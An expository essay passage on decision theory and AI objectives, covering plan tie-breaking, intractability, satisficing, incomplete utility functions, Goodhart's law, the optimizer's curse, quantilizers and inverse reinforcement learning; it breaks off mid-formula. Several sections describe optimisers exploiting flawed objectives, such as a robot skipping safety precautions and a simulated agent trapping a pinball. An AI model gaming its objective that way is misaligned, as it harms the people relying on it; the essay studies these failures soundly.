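M(ε) = {x : EU(x) ≥ EU* − ε}.

M(0) equals M, and raising ε can only add plans. In the example below, utility runs from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best, and margins use the same scale.

The axioms allow an agent to pick any plan that maximises expected utility, even if there are thousands of them, so they determine its choice only when there is exactly one such plan.

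### A plan of twenty bits

Suppose a warehouse robot's plan for the day is a string of 20 bits. The first five bits determine whether it delivers each of five parcels. The other fifteen determine such things as which aisle it uses, where it parks and whether it leaves the lights on. A plan's utility is the share of the parcels the robot delivers, and nothing is uncertain.

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans. A plan has a utility of 1 if it begins with 11111, whatever the other fifteen bits are, so M contains 2¹⁵ = 32,768 plans. They all deliver five parcels, but only half of them leave the lights on, and each of the remaining features is split evenly too. With a margin of 0.2, the set also includes plans that deliver four parcels. There are five ways to miss one parcel, so M(0.2) has 6 × 32,768 = 196,608 members, nearly a fifth of all the plans.

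Which of the 32,768 best plans the robot carries out depends on how its program searches:

| How the program searches | The plan it returns |
|---|---|
| Checks the strings in numerical order and switches only to a better plan | 11111, then fifteen 0s |
| Checks them in the same order but also switches to an equally good plan | 11111, then fifteen 1s |
| Starts from a random string and flips a bit only if that raises utility | 11111, then fifteen bits left over from the starting string |
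| Draws plans like those of past workers until one has a utility of 1 | 11111, then fifteen bits that are mostly what workers would choose |

The two programs that work in numerical order may differ by a single symbol, with one testing for > and the other for ≥, yet their results differ in all fifteen remaining bits. The program that flips bits never changes those fifteen, because changing them doesn't raise utility. They keep the values set by the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator.

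Suppose that past workers chose 1 for each of the fifteen bits 90% of the time. The program that imitates them will return plans with an average of 13.5 bits set to 1, compared with 7.5 if it tossed a fair coin for each bit. About 21% of the time it will return the plan with all fifteen bits set to 1, even though that is only one of the 32,768 best plans.

We therefore can't work out what the robot will probably do by counting the plans in M. If someone argues that the agent's plan will probably have some feature because most of the best plans have it, they are assuming that the search is equally likely to return any of the best plans.

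A model that researchers often use to infer people's preferences from their choices makes this assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it under the name Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice x is proportional to

exp(β × EU(x))

where β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses one of the best options. With β = 20, the robot would deliver all five parcels about 91% of the time. At any β, each of the other fifteen bits would be a coin toss. The model does make a prediction about the lights, then, but only because it gives equally good plans equal probability. None of the four programs in the table need behave that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want richer models for a different reason, which is that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways as well as at random.

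Slight preferences determine which plan a search returns only if the search is thorough and accurate enough to act on them. This matters because a realistic agent might care at least slightly about everything, in which case exact ties would be rare. Suppose each of the fifteen bits adds 0.0001 to utility if it is 1. There is now a single best plan, with a utility of 1.0015, but a search that stops within 0.0015 of the maximum could still return any of the 32,768 plans that deliver all five parcels. If the robot's estimates of utility are off by a thousandth or so, even a thorough search may not find the best plan.

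The fifteen bits in this example do not affect the deliveries. If they did, the search could push them to extremes. Some researchers have proposed agents called quantilizers, which guard against this by choosing at random from the top fraction of plans.

### Why searches stop short of the maximum

A computer can check a million plans almost instantly, but every extra bit in a plan's length doubles the number of possible plans. At a billion plans a second, checking every 60-bit plan would take about 37 years, and checking every 100-bit plan would take about 40 trillion years.

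The robot often doesn't need to check every plan. If each parcel adds to utility separately, it can decide about one parcel at a time and settle the whole plan in twenty decisions. The problem gets harder when the decisions interact, for example because taking one parcel leaves no room for another. Many problems of this kind are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size.

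An as-if maximiser faces this difficulty too, even though it doesn't have to do the calculations. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compared people to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) replies that NP-hardness is a property of the link between situations and choices, however the agent gets from one to the other. Anything that reliably made the best choice in every situation within a reasonable time would itself be a fast method for solving the problem, whether it worked by explicit arithmetic, unconscious processes or the physics of soap bubbles, which some researchers have claimed can solve an NP-hard problem.

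Van Rooij and colleagues consider several ways to avoid this problem. People could have evolved with the right choices already stored, but they face an unlimited variety of new situations. An agent could follow a rule of thumb, but a fast rule must choose differently from a maximiser in infinitely many cases, so it isn't a method for maximising.

The agent could also settle for an approximation, which might be a plan that is nearly as good as the best one, a plan that resembles it, or a plan that is probably identical to it. For many NP-hard problems, finding any of these is as hard as finding the best plan. Even when an agent can be sure of getting a nearly best plan, we may know little about what that plan looks like. Two of the robot's plans can be equally good and differ in fifteen bits out of twenty.

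These results concern methods that must handle every possible case, including contrived ones. A method may still be fast on all the cases an agent normally meets, and the agent may look exactly like a maximiser on those cases. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that its choices must eventually differ from a maximiser's outside that range.

Bales similarly thinks that intractability doesn't refute the claim that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, because a system can approximate the maximum or describe states and actions coarsely enough to make the calculation manageable. But a coarse description also creates ties between plans. If the robot's model of the warehouse includes only the parcels, it can't distinguish between any of the 32,768 best plans, and something other than the robot's utility function determines whether the lights stay on.

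### Utility functions that are easy to maximise

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara works out which utility functions an agent can maximise quickly. He considers agents who make many choices with uncertain results at once, such as picking an option for each of n investments, where no choice restricts the others. With 30 investments and two options for each, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion.

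An investor who cares only about her average total return can choose the better option for each investment without looking at the others. If she dislikes risk, a gamble's value to her depends on whether it tends to pay off when her other investments fail, so she may have to compare whole combinations of options.

Camara proves that this difficulty is general. Maximising a utility function that treats all the quantities alike is NP-hard unless the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each quantity. An investor who cares only about her total income can therefore maximise expected utility quickly only if she is risk-neutral.

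If the function doesn't treat the quantities alike, it can include a limited number of interactions between them. For example, someone deciding where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat can work out what she would buy in each place and then compare the places. Camara's proof of where the limit lies relies on a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

He proves that, for many functions beyond that limit, no fast procedure can both satisfy the expected utility axioms and guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff. Some fast procedures that break the axioms can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as a half. This is a problem for the coherence argument, because an agent may do better by its own standards if it stops trying to satisfy the axioms.

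The result weakens that argument less than it may seem to. Some of the successful procedures break only the continuity axiom, which was the hardest to defend with money pumps, and others choose partly at random. The guarantee also has to hold for every menu, so an agent that meets only easy menus might still be fast and consistent and get close to the best payoff.

### Stopping when a plan is good enough

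In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, proposed replacing maximisation with a method people might be able to use. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that, when choices are at all complex, people perform the calculations the classical theory requires. In his simplest model, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This approach became known as satisficing, and the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the agent's aspiration level.

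Simon gives the example of a man selling a house who will accept any offer of at least $15,000. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. Looking ahead eight moves by each player gave about 10²⁴ possible lines of play, but searching only for clearly won positions let him examine fewer than 100.

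Simon noted that his procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory action exists, or that there is only one. Suppose the robot is satisfied with a utility of 0.8, which 196,608 plans achieve. If the robot checks strings in numerical order, it stops at 01111 followed by fifteen 0s, which delivers four parcels. If it checks them in reverse order, it stops at the first string, all 1s, which delivers five. For maximisers, the order of search affected only the features that the utility function ignored, but for a satisficer it also affects how many parcels arrive.

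A higher aspiration level would leave fewer satisfactory plans, but satisficing doesn't determine how high to set it. Cognitive scientists who use resource-rational analysis try to derive the level from the time and computation that thinking takes. On their account, the agent should use whichever method best balances the quality of its choices against the resources needed to make them.

Suppose the robot draws plans by tossing a fair coin for each bit, keeps the best one so far and pays 0.01 in utility for every plan it draws. If its best plan delivers four parcels, the next draw has a 1 in 32 chance of delivering all five, so on average it adds

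0.2 × 1/32 = 0.00625

which is less than it costs. If its best plan delivers three parcels, the next draw adds

0.2 × 5/32 + 0.4 × 1/32 = 0.04375

on average, so the robot should continue. It therefore stops at the first plan that delivers at least four parcels, and five times out of six that plan delivers exactly four. If a draw cost only 0.005, the robot should hold out for all five.

This calculation supplies the aspiration level missing from Simon's model, but it requires knowing the cost of a draw and the distribution the plans are drawn from. If each parcel had a 90% chance of being in a randomly drawn plan, the robot should hold out for all five even at a cost of 0.01. In every version, the fifteen bits that don't affect deliveries keep whatever values they had in the plan the robot accepted.

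The calculation also takes time, so a robot that wanted to be thorough would have to work out whether it was worth doing. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by having the designer compare whole programs. A perfect chess player would always choose the best move, but no real computer can do this in time. A program that searches until it finds the best move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average. For a given machine, such a program maximises

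V(l) = Σ_E p(E) × U(l, E)

where l is a program, p(E) is the probability of finding itself in environment E, and U(l, E) is the utility of everything that happens when it runs there, including any time it wastes. The utility function is the designer's, and the program doesn't have to contain a copy of it.

This standard excludes any program that thinks for too long, or that stops too early when it had time to continue. But several programs can still tie for best, as they do with the numbers in one of Russell and Subramanian's examples. A machine has three procedures for, say, reading the address on a letter. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and recommend actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The machine must act when the next letter arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 10 seconds, and it uses the best recommendation it has by then.

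If it runs the procedures in order, it finishes the quick one after 2 seconds and the middle one after 7, and never has time for the slow one. The value of this program is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A program that runs only the middle procedure has a recommendation worth 0.5 half of the time, which also comes to 0.25. No other program built from these procedures does better, so both programs are bounded-optimal, but they would sort the same mail differently. If the next letter arrives after 3 seconds, the program that includes the quick procedure has a rough reading of the address and the other has nothing. If it arrives after 6 seconds, the program that skipped the quick procedure has the better reading.

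A designer also has to find a bounded-optimal program. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs, and they say they can't yet identify the best one for chess. For simple machines like the one with three procedures, they can prove that a construction method finds the best program. For anything more complicated, the designer's search is also likely to stop before it finds the best program.

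Supporters of resource-rational analysis have suggested that for people, evolution has already done most of this search. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, test the idea by treating evolution as a search for a design that performs well enough on average across a set of situations. They prove that this search is NP-hard for resource-rational agents and for agents with a toolbox of simple rules in the spirit of Simon. The search remains hard even if "well enough" is far below the best possible performance. By contrast, a program that tries every action and picks the best has a short, fixed description and is easy to find, but it is too slow to use.

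Rich and colleagues leave open the possibility that evolution produced good decision-makers, because their proofs cover every possible set of situations and they suspect that the real world is easier than the general case. But if a search stops at a design that is good enough, which design it finds can depend on where it started, as the robot's plan did. The same may be true of training an AI system, which is also a search over policies.

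### Predicting the result without the moves

We can sometimes predict how things will turn out without knowing an agent's plan. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the results of its moves better than the moves themselves.

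Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. If you have no idea which move it will make, you might give each of 20 moves 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, you have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

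A surprising move by Deep Blue therefore probably means that it has found something you missed and your prospects are worse than you thought, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

We may be unable to say which plan in M(ε) a strong player will choose, but we can predict whatever all the plans in that set have in common. For example, we can predict that a chess program will beat an amateur, and that the robot will deliver all five parcels, or at least four if we allow a margin of 0.2.

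This prediction requires us to know the agent's goal. If someone had set Deep Blue to lose as quickly as possible, it could have used the same skill to do so, and a prediction based on skill alone would have been wrong. Arbital suggests that we might learn something even without knowing the goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. But we would learn much more about the means the aliens used than about the result they wanted.

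We also need to know how competent the agent is at the task and against the opposition it will face. Deep Blue would almost certainly have beaten an amateur, but against Kasparov it won two games, lost one and drew three, so nobody could have confidently predicted that it would win any particular game. Chess players' strength is fairly easy to judge from their long records against one another, but a new system doing an unfamiliar task may have no such record.

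Even if we know both things, we can predict only the features that the objective determines. A program that maximises its chance of winning may win in 30 moves or 90, by checkmate or because its opponent resigns. Its objective doesn't favour a quick win over a slow one if both are equally certain. Knowing who will win is therefore little help in predicting when the game will end, and knowing that all the parcels will arrive is no help in predicting the warehouse's electricity bill.

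The harder the task, the fewer plans achieve it, and the more we may be able to predict about the agent's actions. If only one move avoids checkmate, anyone who can find that move can predict that a strong player will make it. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple games, where people may already know the best play and no program can surprise them with anything better. But even then, several moves may be equally good. In noughts and crosses, all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play perfectly, so we know that a perfect player won't lose, but not where it will put its first mark.

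## What happens to things the utility function omits or misjudges?

A search does not determine features that have no effect on its objective, but an exact search pushes any feature that does affect the objective, even slightly, as far as it can. When people leave something they care about out of a utility function, the damage therefore depends largely on whether that thing still affects the objective.

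In the warehouse example, fifteen of the twenty bits had no effect on the robot's utility. Suppose each of those bits stands for a precaution, such as slowing down at a blind corner or keeping a fire exit clear. A 1 means the robot skips the precaution, which saves a little time and adds 0.01 to its utility. The 32,768 plans that deliver all five parcels no longer tie. The single best plan skips all fifteen precautions and scores 1 + 15 × 0.01 = 1.15.

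Suppose the owner loses 0.1 in utility for each precaution the robot skips, and otherwise agrees with the robot's utility function.

| Plan, with all five parcels delivered | Robot's utility | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every precaution | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin for each precaution (average) | 1.075 | 0.325 |
| Skips every precaution | 1.15 | −0.35 |

The same thing happens with a quantity such as speed, which has many possible values rather than a bit's two. If driving faster saves time, the robot speeds up until it reaches the motor's limit or starts dropping parcels. It stops speeding up only when going faster no longer improves its objective, and by then it may be driving far faster than the owner would have chosen.

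### An objective that covers only some of what matters

Features that a utility function omits often compete with the ones it includes for time, money or space. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. The world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which combinations of attributes, s, are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a utility function that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot gradually changes the world until its own utility is as high as possible.

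Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the utility function omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the function includes.

This may be harmless if the floors are acceptably high. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. For any utility level u, however low, the robot will bring utility below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for each u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or brings utility below u.

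Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. The condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and no attribute ever becomes almost free. Without diminishing returns, an omission may cost nothing. If U = A + B and the only constraint is A + B ≤ 10, a robot that cares only about A can move everything from B to A and leave the total at 10.

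One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, that the site starts at the values in the first row, and that the system treats revenue and engagement alike.

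| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first, because revenue and engagement start out low and a little more of either is worth a lot. Total value then falls below its starting level. The theorem covers only where the process ends, so it doesn't establish how long the improvement lasts.

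Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain by its measure is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes nobody has told the robot about. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something omitted for a tiny gain before anyone can react, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

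If the robot wastes nothing, whatever it takes from one attribute goes into another. People can then guarantee an improvement by always naming the attributes with the highest sensitivity and updating the list before the order changes. In the website example, this means maximising revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stopping. If people can also hold the omitted attributes constant, they can reach the best possible state by repeatedly having the robot trade the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one. Both methods require the robot to work slowly compared with its supervisors and not obstruct them. The supervisors must also know what they currently care about most, including things they can't easily measure.

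### When a proxy stays useful

An objective can mention everything that matters and still get some of it wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy, a reward function that only approximates what its designer wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first baseline is a robot following a policy chosen without any knowledge of its surroundings or its designer's wishes, which probably falls over and does no harm. The second is a highly capable robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function and rearranges the world to suit it.

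They prove that, under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable, much as stopping the website's system partway did. Much of the argument depends on the condition that maximising an arbitrary reward function would leave the designer with almost nothing, while the present state of affairs is worth far more. This condition is plausible for an agent that can remake the world, but much less so for one that can only reorder a list of videos.

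Other recent work concerns Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where the true goal keeps improving as the proxy does from cases where it gets as bad as possible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the result depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error, the gap between proxy and goal. A very high proxy score still suggests a good outcome if they are more common in the goal, but further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful if they are more common in the error.

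For example, suppose the true quality of plans follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program scores them perfectly, except that a bug adds between 100 and 1,000 points to one plan in a thousand. The best-scoring of 10 plans has an average quality of about 1.5, because the bug rarely affects any of them. Among 10,000 plans, the bug affects about ten, and the winner is almost certainly the one it gave the most points. Its average quality is about 0, no better than a plan picked at random. If the plans that trigger the bug were worse than average, searching 10,000 plans would, on average, give a worse result than picking one at random.

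### The optimizer's curse

Even small, unbiased errors make the chosen option look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose every option is worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the option with the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error.

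| Number of options | Average estimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Every option is worth 0, so these figures are also the average disappointment. A more thorough search therefore increases the average disappointment here, although the option it picks is no worse than any other.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler's original paper understated the remaining disappointment because of a simulation error. For three options with true values spaced 1 apart, it gave an average disappointment of 0.22, which their 2007 correction raised to 0.54. For a spacing of 3, the correction gives 0.07.

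Their remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value. Suppose that before seeing any estimates, we expect true values to be normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. If an estimate v has a standard error of σ, the adjusted value is

m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The less reliable an estimate is, the closer the adjustment brings it to m. If every estimate is equally reliable and m is the same for all the options, the adjustment lowers our expectations without changing the choice. Otherwise it can change the choice. With m = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 becomes 1, while an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5 becomes 1.2, so the second option is better despite its lower estimate.

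Adjusting the estimates removes the bias completely when the prior and the error model are right. Each adjusted value is then the average true value of options with that evidence. Choosing the highest one adds no evidence, because the choice depends only on estimates we have already taken into account. An expected utility maximiser with correct credences therefore gets, on average, the value it expects from the option it chooses, however many options it searches.

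If the prior is wrong, some bias remains. Suppose all the options are worth 0 but we assume τ = 1. The formula then halves every estimate, and the best-looking of 100 options still looks about 1.25 better than it is. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that people's priors will generally be wider than the true distribution, so the correction will usually be too small. One response is to use a hierarchical model, which estimates τ from the data. If 100 estimates vary no more than their standard errors predict, the true values probably differ very little, and the model moves all the estimates close to their average.

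The adjustment also fails if the estimates share an error that the model doesn't allow for. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no method of assignment could produce more employment than a random one. They evaluated it in the usual way, using a statistical model to predict how people would have fared in other cities, and still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

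Researchers often try to prevent this by using one half of the data to choose the assignments and the other half to evaluate them. That removes errors that arose by chance in one half. But if the models fitted to both halves wrongly assume, say, that employment rises in a straight line with years of schooling, both will overrate the same assignments. Bastani and colleagues prefer to evaluate a method using only people who had been randomly assigned to the city the method would have chosen. After they shared their criticism, one team with a published study produced estimates without such a model to establish that its method brought gains.

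No adjustment of this kind can repair a utility function that omits something. The warehouse robot knows exactly how much utility its function assigns to each plan, so it has no error to correct. The adjustment would help only if the robot were uncertain about what the owner wants and treated the utility function it was given as evidence of that.

### Choosing at random from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a way to limit the harm from omissions without knowing what was omitted. A quantilizer starts with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a human worker might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution and picks an action from that fraction at random. With q = 1 it imitates the worker, and as q approaches 0 it gets closer to maximising expected utility among the actions the worker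 might take.

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, and let c(a) be a cost that its utility function leaves out. The cost can be zero but not negative. Then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a, and so

Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ γ(a)c(a).

The first line holds because the quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so they sum to 1. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the second line. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million of the workers' plans would start a fire, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 starts one at most once in 10,000 plans, however highly such plans score. If the highest-scoring plan would start a fire, a maximiser would choose it every time.

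Suppose the warehouse workers deliver each parcel 60% of the time and skip each precaution 10% of the time, independently. About 7.8% of their plans deliver all five parcels.

| How the robot chooses | Parcels delivered | Precautions skipped | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the workers | 3 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Quantilizes with q = 0.078 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Quantilizes with q = 0.0078 | 5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
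| Maximises | 5 | 15 | −0.35 |

The figures are averages. Keeping the best 7.8% of plans selects only for more parcels. Keeping the best tenth of those selects for skipped precautions, because those plans differ in no other way that adds to the robot's utility. The best value of q therefore depends on the costs that the utility function omits, which the designer may not know.

MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of γ and do badly in repeated games. Under the bound, a robot that quantilizes afresh each day with q = 0.1 could make a harmful ten-day sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under γ. Quantilizing once over complete ten-day plans limits the factor to 10. A quantilizer also can't choose a plan that has zero probability under γ and rarely chooses one that is extremely unlikely, so it will miss most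 of the brilliant ideas that no worker would have had.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives no guarantee if the omitted features can be benefits as well as harms, of any size. Suppose half of the workers' plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, but if all the harmful plans score above the others, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful plans and loses 1,000 every time.

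Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and maximisers in three simple simulated tasks. In one, a pinball game, the program could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The maximisers exploited the flawed objective in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in a task that involved hopping, and only with q = 0.01. Imitation did slightly better in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. Carey's programs also had to learn the distribution from a limited number of human games, so they only approximated true quantilizers. According to a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

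### Can strong optimisation confine a system?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. Optimising a machine for one task removes whatever the task doesn't need, which is why a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. He expects optimisation to have the same effect on AI systems if their objectives are limited in space, time and scope, and penalise resource use and side effects. The components of such a system, he argues, would have no spare capacity for thinking about unrelated goals such as world domination.

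The twenty-bit example supports him to the extent that the bits affect utility. If setting any of the fifteen bits to 1 lowers utility by 0.01, an exact search sets all of them to 0. An exact search that might previously have left the lights on will now always turn them off, and an inexact search will do so more reliably the more thorough it is.

But penalising resource use can also make an omission worse. The robot skipped its precautions because skipping them saved time. If its utility function had not penalised time, the search could have either included or skipped them. When the function penalises time but not danger, the robot skips them all. Similarly, a racing car designer who cares only about speed and weight will leave out the airbags as well as the passenger seats.

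Drexler's condition about side effects is meant to prevent this, but someone still has to decide which effects count. Holding omitted attributes constant in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model raises the same difficulty. Drexler suggests training a separate model to predict what people would approve of. It could cover far more than any list people wrote by hand, but its predictions would contain errors, and a strong search would tend to select plans whose approval the model overestimates. Using the model to flag plans for people to check would be safer than having the robot maximise the model's score.

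Drexler's argument is stronger when applied to how engineers build a system than to how the finished system chooses plans. A robot with no arm can't pile boxes against the fire exit, whatever its utility function is. This protection lasts only as long as developers find it cheaper to leave out unneeded abilities. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. But large language models now translate well and can also plan a route, because developers have found it worthwhile to train one general system for many tasks.

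## Do past choices or training results fix an agent's goals?

Past choices and training results don't fix an agent's goals. Different combinations of credences, goals and habits of reasoning can produce the same behaviour in some situations and different behaviour in others. An observer can narrow the possibilities by watching the agent in more kinds of situation, or by assuming something about it, for example that it makes no mistakes.

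### Exchanging credence for utility

Savage's theorem derives an agent's credences and utilities from its preferences. The credences are unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. If we drop that assumption, we can choose any positive number k(s) for each state s and define

Cr′(s) = k(s) × Cr(s) / Z

U′(o, s) = U(o) / k(s)

where Z is the sum of k(s) × Cr(s) over all the states, so that the new credences add up to 1. When we multiply credence by utility, k(s) cancels. The new expected utility of every action is its old one divided by Z, and the agent makes the same choices as before.

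Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in a dry day, and each dollar is worth 1 to her in either case. Let k be 1 for rain and 3 for a dry day. The products are 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to Z = 2, and dividing them by Z gives new credences of 0.25 and 0.75. The new utilities are those of a second person, Ben, for whom each dollar is worth a third as much on a dry day as on a rainy one.

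| Bet | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $12 if it rains | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.25 × 12 = 3 |
| $12 if it is dry | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |
| $9 either way | 9 | 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.5 |

Ben's figures are always half of Ann's, so they accept and refuse the same bets. As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, we could have given Ben any credences, as long as neither was zero. Savage's axioms can't exclude Ben because they are conditions on preferences, and his are the same as Ann's.

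Ordinary circumstances can mislead an observer in this way. Suppose an investor cares only about dollars and thinks a government is equally likely to win or lose an election. A peso will be worth $1 if the government wins and $3 if it loses. She is therefore indifferent between getting 3 pesos if it wins and 1 peso if it loses. Someone who saw only her bets in pesos, and assumed a peso was always worth the same to her, would conclude that she gave the government a 25% chance of winning.

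Knowing the agent's credences doesn't settle its utilities either. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that when we compare actions within the same state, we can add any fixed amount to the utility of everything that happens in that state without changing the comparison. For example, someone who is miserable whenever it rains may place the same bets on the weather as someone who doesn't mind rain.

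New evidence won't make Ann and Ben bet differently, provided they agree on how strong it is. If they hear a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before a dry day, Ann's credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and Ben's from 1/4 to 2/5, but they still make the same bets.

They would behave differently if they could control the weather. Suppose both will get $9 whatever happens, and someone offers them a button that guarantees rain. Ann doesn't care, because $9 is worth 9 to her in any weather. Ben's expected utility would rise from 4.5 to 9, so he presses it. A machine that has only bet on events may later gain the power to influence them, and we can't tell from its betting record whether it would use that power. A single press wouldn't prove that Ben values money more in the rain, since he might just like rain. To find out which, we would have to vary how much money was at stake.

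Some decision theorists think choices can reveal an agent's credences only if the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disagrees, because the choices of some agents that don't maximise expected utility reveal more about their credences. For example, an agent might have a set of probabilities and judge each act by whichever of them gives it the lowest expected utility. The probabilities it uses then change from act to act, so a single k(s) for each state may no longer cancel in every case. This argument assumes that the agent's utilities don't depend on both the act and the state in some special way. If the agent maximises expected utility and can't influence the states, its choices still don't reveal its credences.

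Elliott stresses in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that representation theorems give unique credences and utilities only if we assume a particular decision rule and a particular form for the credence and utility functions. He also points out that credences respond to perception and reasoning as well as guiding choices. If we know that Ben has read a forecast giving a 50% chance of rain, we have some reason to doubt that his credence in rain is 0.25, even if all his bets are consistent with it.

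### Inferring a reward function

The same difficulty affects inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward function an agent is maximising from a whole sequence of its actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere explains any policy, because it makes all policies equally good. They proposed looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

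That excludes the zero function, but many others remain. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at each step. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that we can choose any function Φ of the state and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

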